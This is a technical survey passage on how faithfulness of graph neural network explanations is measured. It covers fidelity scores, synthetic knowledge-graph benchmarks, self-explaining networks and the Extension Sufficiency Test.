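Deleting a fixed share of a large explanation can remove a lot of the graph, and some models break down after very small changes. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) address both problems in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with up to 10% of their parts missing at random, and the test never removes more than that share of the input. If an explanation contains 40 of a graph's 100 edges, deleting half of it would remove 20 edges, but the cap limits the deletion to 10.

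ROAR, an earlier method, retrains the model on inputs with the explainer's chosen parts removed. This requires a new model for every explainer, and the shape of the removed part can reveal the correct label. If an explainer always cut a cat-shaped hole out of pictures of cats, the retrained model could recognise cats by the hole. F-Fidelity avoids both problems by fine-tuning one copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed and using that copy to test every explainer.

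Zheng and colleagues tested the scores on images, time series and text by adding more and more noise to an explanation. On one image dataset, using GradCAM explanations, they measured how well each deletion score ranked the noisier explanations as worse, on a scale from −1 (perfect order) to 1 (reversed order). Ordinary fidelity got 0.81, ROAR 0.99, robust fidelity 0.20 and F-Fidelity −0.60. On text, ordinary fidelity already worked almost perfectly.

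The accuracy a model loses when part of its input is hidden largely predicts whether the extra work will help. Hiding 10% of an image lowered one model's accuracy from 73% to 42%, while hiding 10% of a sentence lowered another's only from 82% to 80%. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking this loss first and using ordinary fidelity if it is small.

The F-Fidelity paper also proves that, under idealised assumptions, the method can reveal the right size for an explanation. Its deletion score rises until the explanation covers the most influential group of inputs, and later falls. But with the default settings, the theorem guarantees the fall only for explanations larger than 20% of the input. In WN18RR that is more than 17,000 facts, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing between an explanation of 5 facts and one of 25.

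Other methods deal with distribution shift while searching for the explanation. *MixupExplainer* (2023) adapts mixup, which augments data by blending training examples, to make explanations generalise better. XGExplainer (Kubo and Difallah, 2024) trains a second GNN on randomly sampled subgraphs and uses that network to learn its edge scores. RAW-Explainer's evaluator uses the same idea but drops distant edges more often.

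### Whether a substitute tests the right model

A fine-tuned copy or a separate evaluator may rely on different paths from the model that made the prediction. Suppose the original Drug A model used only the protein path. A copy trained on graphs with random gaps would often find that path broken, so it would probably learn the similar-drug path as a backup. Deleting the protein path would then barely change the copy's answer, and the test would mark the path as unnecessary even though the original model depended on it entirely.

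Zheng and colleagues reply that random gaps favour no particular class and so should leave the main decision boundaries intact. They found high agreement between one image model and its fine-tuned copy on complete images, but agreement fell as they trained the copy with larger gaps. In their test on boiler sensor data, fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy from 82.2% to 86.4%, so the copy must have given different answers from the original in at least 4% of cases. Even full agreement on complete inputs would not show that the two models use the same evidence, as the Drug A case illustrates.

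*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* takes the stricter position that the model being explained is usually a black box that testers can't retrain. Its method deletes edges at random and needs only the model's outputs. The test therefore evaluates the model being explained, but it answers the weaker question described above.

Kubo and colleagues use their evaluator to guide the search and the original NBFNet to grade the final subgraphs. They freeze the evaluator while learning the edge scores, since otherwise it could learn to rely on edges with low scores. Using separate models for search and grading seems the best of the compromises, because an error in the evaluator can produce a worse explanation but can't inflate its grade. However, grading with the original NBFNet brings back distribution shift. Kubo and colleagues argue that the comparison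 is still fair because every explainer is tested under the same conditions, but those conditions can favour some subgraph shapes over others, as PGExplainer's lead on FB15k-237 with a fine-tuned NBFNet suggests.

### Remedies on knowledge graphs

The RAW-Explainer experiments used four knowledge graphs to directly test evaluators trained on damaged graphs. KGExplainer also relies on a substitute, a GNN trained to imitate an embedding model. The robust fidelity and NICE experiments used synthetic graphs and molecules, the F-Fidelity experiments used no graphs, and the study of deletion and blocking used only graph classification.

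Robust fidelity may not transfer well with its usual settings. They assume that a graph missing 10% of the edges outside the explanation is still similar enough to the original model's training data. But on NELL-995, the ordinary NBFNet loses most of its accuracy when 10% of edges are randomly deleted, so Robust Fidelity− would be poor for almost any explanation of that model. NBFNet on NELL-995 clearly needs some preparation for missing edges, according to the check that Zheng and colleagues recommend. Deleting random edges only near the query would disrupt the model less, and would also match the set of facts from which most explanations are drawn.

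MixupExplainer is difficult to apply to link prediction because it needs multiple graphs to mix. A set of molecules provides them, but link prediction usually has one large graph. The neighbourhoods of other queries could perhaps be used instead.

Deleting a few facts and retraining an embedding model from scratch largely avoids distribution shift, because the new model was never trained on those facts. The objection to substitutes also applies to the retrained model, but less strongly, because the test is usually meant to find out what the model would have learned without those facts.

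## Whether the subgraphs show what the model relies on

Fidelity scores and retraining tests are based on how the model's output changes, not on comparison with a known correct explanation. Some researchers instead build graphs in which they know why each label or link is true, and check whether an explainer finds that reason.

### Patterns planted in synthetic graphs

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer this way in 2019. They attached small patterns, such as five-node "houses", to random graphs and trained networks to recognise the nodes in those patterns. GNNExplainer picked out the planted edges 17.1% more accurately on average than methods based on gradients and attention weights. PGExplainer soon did better on the same kind of test. The graphs Ying and colleagues used were not knowledge graphs.

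The test assumes that the network uses the whole pattern. If nodes in the random part of the graph tend to have more links than nodes in a house, a network could recognise houses largely by counting links. An explainer that correctly reported this would lose points for missing the rest of the house. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) similarly warns that the part of a molecule experts have marked as important may not contain all the useful evidence, and that a network can also exploit a spurious correlation elsewhere in the molecule.

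When an explainer finds the planted edges, that is better evidence of what the network relies on than when it misses them. GNNExplainer gets information about the planted pattern only through the network, so it would be unlikely to find those edges repeatedly if the network did not use them. This argument is weaker for methods designed to favour a certain shape, such as PaGE-Link, which favours short paths.

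### Reference explanations for family relationships

In a knowledge graph, logical rules can supply the correct explanations. Halliwell (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations of Relational Graph Convolutional Network Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs*, used a program that applies rules to a graph and records which facts triggered each one. If the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the two "has parent" facts become the reference explanation for the "has grandparent" fact. Halliwell's first two datasets, Royalty-20k and Royalty-30k, have exactly one reference explanation per fact. An explanation is scored by its Jaccard similarity to the reference, which is the number of facts the two share divided by the number that appear in either.

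Most facts have more than one possible explanation. Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue's *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* therefore introduces FrenchRoyalty-200k (FR200K), a graph of French royal families with three to nine possible explanations for each relation. Forty-two people rated how intuitive each explanation was. One of the paper's scores, max-Jaccard, compares the explainer's output with the reference explanation it matches best. Another, generalised F1, combines precision and recall and gives more credit for explanations that people rated highly.

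For Drug A, the reference explanations would be the protein path and the similar-drug path. An explanation containing either path alone gets a max-Jaccard of 1, while one containing both gets 0.5, because half of its facts are outside the best-matching reference, even though the model uses both paths. The measure suits a reader who wants one good reason, but it penalises an explanation that includes everything the model used.

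Halliwell and colleagues trained an R-GCN on FR200K and explained it with GNNExplainer and ExplaiNE, which scores a link by how much the prediction changes when that link is weaker or missing:

| Relation | R-GCN accuracy | GNNExplainer, generalised F1 | ExplaiNE, generalised F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brother | 0.878 | 0.180 | 0.253 |
| Sister | 0.826 | 0.126 | 0.200 |
| Grandparent | 0.822 | 0.129 | 0.177 |
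| Child | 0.804 | 0.114 | 0.180 |
| Parent | 0.800 | 0.095 | 0.195 |
| Spouse | 0.786 | 0.083 | 0.165 |
| All | 0.810 | 0.114 | 0.182 |

These scores are very low, and people's ratings aren't the main cause. Max-Jaccard ignores the ratings and is just as low, at 0.110 for GNNExplainer and 0.174 for ExplaiNE. A method would average about 0.11 if one in nine of its explanations exactly matched a reference and the rest had nothing in common with any reference.

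GNNExplainer looked much better in the PaGE-Link experiments, where it also explained an R-GCN and had an AUC of 0.829. But with that AUC, about 17% of incorrect edges outscore a typical correct one. In a neighbourhood of 1,000 edges, that correct edge would rank about 170th, far too low to appear in a short explanation.

Halliwell asks whether an inaccurate explanation comes from a flawed explainer or from a model that never learned the relationship. The R-GCN may be partly responsible, because GNNExplainer's scores in the table follow the R-GCN's accuracy almost exactly from one relation to the next. One would expect this pattern if the R-GCN had partly learned shortcuts instead of the family rules. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only six relations, and they also differ in how many explanations are possible.

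Two later synthetic datasets, FRUNI and FTREE, test whether explainers can spot predictions that depend on indirectly connected links. Kelpie and CRIAGE are weak at this by design, because each returns facts about only one end of the prediction. Martin, Besold and Kumari (2023) introduced the datasets in *FRUNI and FTREE synthetic knowledge graphs for evaluating explainability* and ran four recent explainers on them. FRUNI describes university students and FTREE describes family trees, and users can set each graph's size and noise level. *LinkLogic* (Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues, 2024) also offers a benchmark, along with a new explanation method.

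### Whether an explanation helps someone guess the prediction

An explanation can also be useful because it lets a reader anticipate what the model will predict. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), in *LP-DIXIT*, measure this with a language model in place of a human reader. The language model receives an incomplete triple such as (Drug A, treats, ?) and names the entity it thinks is missing, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanation's value is

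*F* = *I*(guess with explanation) − *I*(guess without explanation)

where *I* is 1 if the guess matches the link predictor's answer and 0 otherwise. An explanation gets 1 if it turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference. The target is the predictor's own answer, whether or not that answer is true.

*GRAINSACK* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) turns the procedure into a software library that trains the link predictor, runs the explainers and scores the results. The library can also check the language model's verdicts against FR200K, FRUNI and FTREE. This check is meaningful for FR200K, which has human ratings. But the library treats every reference explanation in the two synthetic datasets as valuable, so a language model that rated all explanations helpful would get a perfect score on them.

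The LP-DIXIT experiments showed overall agreement with people's judgements, and the most effective explanations consisted of a single fact. These results support showing readers shorter explanations, but they don't establish that the predictor relied on the fact shown.

The fact (Drug C, treats, Disease B) contains the answer to the query. A language model that sees it is likely to guess Disease B, so the fact gets a score of 1 even if the predictor used only the protein path. XGRAG's reference labels have a similar bias towards facts that resemble the answer. CRIAGE's one-fact explanations always contain the answer, which could partly explain why single facts do well. To control for this problem, the library includes a baseline that picks random facts about the object. If those facts score nearly as well as an explainer's, most of the benefit comes from naming the answer.

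Conversely, even a perfectly faithful explanation can't score above 0 if the language model already learned in training that Drug A treats Disease B. LP-DIXIT, like the survey in which people preferred KGExplainer's explanations, measures how an explanation affects its reader, so it can't replace a test on the predictor itself.

### Networks that choose their own subgraph

Some designers try to avoid the problem by building the explanation into the prediction. One part of the network selects a subgraph and another predicts from it, so the explanation is a step in the computation rather than a guess made afterwards.

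*Interpretable High-order Knowledge Graph Neural Network for Predicting Synthetic Lethality* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses this design on a biomedical knowledge graph with 54,012 entities and about 2.2 million facts. Two genes are synthetically lethal if a cell survives the loss of either one but not both. A drug that blocks one of the genes can therefore kill cancer cells that have already lost the other, while sparing healthy cells.

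Their model, DGIB4SL, starts with the entities that lie near both genes and the edges between them. It gives each edge a probability of being kept, draws a subgraph using the same kind of smooth formula as PGExplainer, turns the subgraph into a vector and predicts from the vector. Because a pair of genes can be lethal for several reasons, it does this three times for each pair. Training minimises

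average over *k* of [−*I*(*Y*; *G*ₖ) + *β*₁ *I*(*G*; *G*ₖ)] − *β*₂ det(*L*)

The part in brackets is the information bottleneck for subgraph *G*ₖ. The determinant rewards differences between the subgraphs' vectors. For two vectors, it is the squared area of the parallelogram they span, which is 0 if the vectors are identical, 0.36 for (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

For the genes BRCA1 and E2F1, one explanation involves failed DNA repair and another involves stalled DNA copying. Both are plausible because they fit known biology. DGIB4SL also predicted lethal gene pairs better than 13 other models.

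The evidence that its explanations are faithful is weaker. Chen and colleagues report an "infidelity" of 6,200, compared with 58,000 for the best of four models that use attention or similar weights. In its standard form, infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the edge scores predict and the actual change. An infidelity of 6,200 means a typical error of about 79. If the output is a probability, it can't change by more than 1, so giving every edge a score of zero would have produced a far lower infidelity. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between models.

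The diversity score has a similar problem. DGIB4SL scores 1.67 and the next-best method 1.59, but a determinant of this kind can't exceed 1 for vectors of length 1. The figures therefore partly reflect the vectors' lengths.

Replacing the bottleneck with attention left DGIB4SL's accuracy about the same. Chen and colleagues expected this, since attention can also extract the information needed to predict a label, even if it doesn't faithfully reflect how the model behaves. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the bottleneck improved the explanations.

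The displayed subgraph also differs from the classifier's input. For the BRCA1 example, Chen and colleagues displayed only edges with probabilities above 0.58 in one subgraph and above 0.76 in the other. The model removes edges but no nodes, so the classifier can still use the features of every nearby entity, including those the displayed subgraph omits. The compression weight *β*₁ is only 0.0001, so training penalizes the model little for retaining information.

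Stability was checked by training the model three times and comparing the edge weights for one pair of genes. The spread of the weights was similar each time, whereas it varied for an attention-based model. But two runs could have the same spread and still give the high weights to different edges.

### Accurate predictions with degenerate explanations

An explanation can be unfaithful even when the classifier reads only the chosen subgraph, because the selector has seen the whole graph. The selector can compute the answer itself and encode it in its choice of subgraph, as in the earlier example where e5 merely signalled a yes. In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues proved that the training objectives of five published designs allow this.

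Their theorem concerns graphs that all contain the same few nodes, one to stand for each possible label. The selector returns the node for the correct label, and the classifier predicts whichever label the returned node stands for. Every prediction is correct, and an explanation can't be smaller than one node, so training has nothing left to improve. The theorem assumes that the graph fully determines the label and that the selector's scores are all-or-nothing.

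The shared nodes simplify the proof, but the problem can arise without them. Different nodes can encode the same label in different graphs, and small subgraphs can encode it if single nodes can't. Knowledge graphs would contain many entities that could be used this way, since the same well-connected entities appear near many queries. However, the experiments used graphs made from coloured nodes, images of digits, molecules and sentences, and no knowledge graphs.

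In the coloured-node task, the label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant. A degenerate network returns the violet node when blue is ahead and the green node otherwise. Take a graph with five red nodes and three blue ones, which gets the green node as its explanation. Common tests of faithfulness give these results:

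| Test | What the network does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete random edges | the colour counts are the same, so it returns green again | looks sufficient |
| Keep only the green node | zero red and zero blue is a tie, so it returns green again | looks sufficient |
| Remove the green node | the classifier loses its signal and outputs 0.5 | looks necessary |
| Keep the green, violet and two blue nodes | blue is now ahead, so it returns violet | not sufficient |

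Only the last test reveals that the explanation is flawed. The test that removes the green node is especially misleading because removing the node breaks the code, which changes the output just as removing real evidence would.

### Adding back parts of the graph

Azzolin and colleagues base their new measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), on the kind of test in the table's last row. It keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in the prediction:

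EST(*R*, *G*) = max *d*(prediction on *G*, prediction on *G*′), over all *G*′ with *R* ⊆ *G*′ ⊆ *G*

Here *R* is the explanation and *d* measures the distance between predictions. Trying every *G*′ would take too long, so the program samples a limited number.

To compare EST with older measures, they trained networks to return irrelevant explanations chosen in advance, usually at little cost in accuracy. The table shows the percentage of these explanations that each measure rejected after trying 50 altered graphs per explanation. The ranges cover three network designs:

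| Data | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− | Swapping the rest of the graph | EST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured nodes | 15–27 | 12–32 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Digits | 38–58 | 65–93 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 4–5 | 21–70 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 9–44 | 8–51 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

Each of the older measures does badly on at least one kind of data. EST is the most consistent, but it still misses about half of the bad explanations for coloured nodes and many of those for sentences. Its rejection rate rises to about 65% with more samples.

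Every explanation in this comparison was bad, so a measure that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Azzolin and colleagues therefore also tested explanations that contained all the relevant information. EST accepted these, while two other measures wrongly rejected them. Distribution shift can still make EST reject a faithful explanation, because the network may give an odd output for an unfamiliar partial graph. Azzolin and colleagues tolerate this risk because they think accepting a misleading explanation is worse.

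Networks trained in the ordinary way gave mixed results:

| Data | Network | Accuracy | Explanations rejected by EST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% |

GSAT's explanations of digits mostly highlighted the digit, while SMGNN's highlighted background pixels. SMGNN did well on sentences, where it picked out emotional words. So degenerate explanations aren't inevitable, but neither a network's design nor its accuracy reliably predicts whether they will occur. Azzolin and colleagues tuned these networks to return small explanations, and the failures may be less common in networks tuned less strongly for size.

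GSAT got a perfect EST result on sentences because the network returned the entire graph as its explanation, which left nothing to add back. EST therefore can't distinguish an explanation padded with irrelevant facts from a precise one.

### What the smallest explanation leaves out

The smallest subgraph that preserves a label can be a poor explanation even without a code, as the earlier "trivial explanations" showed. The 2025 analysis by Azzolin and colleagues also compares such subgraphs with prime implicants, a stricter kind of explanation from formal logic. A prime implicant keeps the label no matter which other parts of the graph one adds back, and no smaller part of it does the same. So an explanation passes a complete version of EST exactly when it contains a prime implicant.

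The Drug A prediction has two of them, the protein path (e1, e2) and the similar-drug path (e3, e4). Azzolin and colleagues prove two results that hold for any classifier:

- An explanation is fully sufficient if and only if it contains at least one prime implicant.
- It has some degree of necessity if and only if it shares something with every prime implicant.

The protein path is sufficient but not necessary, because it shares no edge with the other path. Its necessity is therefore zero, and so is any faithfulness score that takes the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity. Adding e3 makes the set both sufficient and necessary, which is why the smallest such sets for Drug A had three edges.

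The model does use the protein path, so it would be harsh to call the path unfaithful. The zero means the explanation is incomplete. Listing all the prime implicants would complete it, but that is impractical for large graphs, and the result can be too big to read.

Explanations of negative answers can be more misleading. Suppose a classifier accepts a graph only if every node has an edge, and it rejects a graph of three nodes because one of them is isolated. It would also reject any of the three nodes taken alone, since a single node has no edge, so each node counts as a smallest explanation of the rejection. A search could easily return one of the two connected nodes, though neither caused the rejection.

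The 2025 analysis also proves that the training objectives of popular self-explaining networks favor these smallest subgraphs. The proof assumes the classifier correctly labels any graph it receives. The 2026 theorem drops this assumption and lets the classifier learn a code, so the explanations can be completely irrelevant rather than just incomplete.

Research on graph networks in general also supports caution about any single score. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) show in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) had already found limitations in both self-explainable networks and the measures of faithfulness.

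### Whether an explanation helps train a better network

Zhang and colleagues use explanations to train new networks. Their test assumes that the true cause of a label remains a good predictor when other features of the data change. For each explainer, they find the connected pattern that it highlights most often and mark the matching nodes in the training graphs. They then train a new network with a penalty for responding to unmarked nodes, and test it on graphs that differ from the training graphs, for example on heavier molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage improvement over an ordinary network:

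EGS = 100 × (guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the EGS is 5%.

They trained 11,200 networks on synthetic graphs and molecules. When the guide was the planted pattern or the part marked by experts, the scores for one type of network ranged from 0.01% to 10.58%. On one set of molecules, most of the eight explainers also improved accuracy, though by much less than the experts' annotations did. These explainers had evidently found some of the right structure. Input×Gradient, which did well in the edge-deletion tests described earlier, reduced accuracy on two of the four splits.

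The positive scores are somewhat inflated. Each is the best of three results on different test sets, so even a useless guide would tend to score above zero by chance. The many zero scores on graphs with planted triangles aren't informative, because explanations there often reduced to a three-node path that matched almost everything. That left no nodes to penalise, so the guided network was the same as the ordinary one.

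An explanation can also score well on EGS by capturing what determines the label in the data, even if the original network used something else. If the network had learned a spurious shortcut, a faithful explanation would reveal it, but training a new network on that explanation would probably give a low score. A developer looking for the network's mistakes would want that explanation despite its low score.

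### A failure on neutrino data

In *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025) tested the standard GNNExplainer and seven variants on NuGraph2, a GNN that sorts signals in a neutrino detector by the type of particle that caused them, with 95% accuracy. Each variant targeted one type of particle or only the correct or incorrect predictions. A good explanation would have a Fidelity− near 0 and a Fidelity+ near 1. On an event that the network had partly misclassified, Fidelity+ was between 0.948 and 0.962 for every version, but Fidelity− was also high, between 0.948 and 0.960, which is a clear negative result.

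Voetberg and colleagues suspect that the graph has too many redundant edges. NuGraph2 did just as well when they limited the number of edges per node, so many edges do seem unnecessary. But redundancy alone would normally make both fidelity scores low, because the network could predict about as well from either the subgraph or the rest of the graph.

The two fidelity scores may also have been nearly equal because GNNExplainer gave almost all the edges similar scores. If every edge has a score near 0.5, applying the mask weakens the graph in much the same way as applying its opposite. The search may have failed to separate the edges, and Voetberg and colleagues say that it did not reach a satisfactory minimum.

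The result covers one network and one family of explainers, with scores reported for only one event, so it doesn't show that NuGraph2 is impossible to explain. NuGraph2's edges also differ from those of a knowledge graph because they join nearby signals by a geometric rule and have no physical meaning. Even a successful search would therefore have returned connections that a physicist would find hard to interpret.
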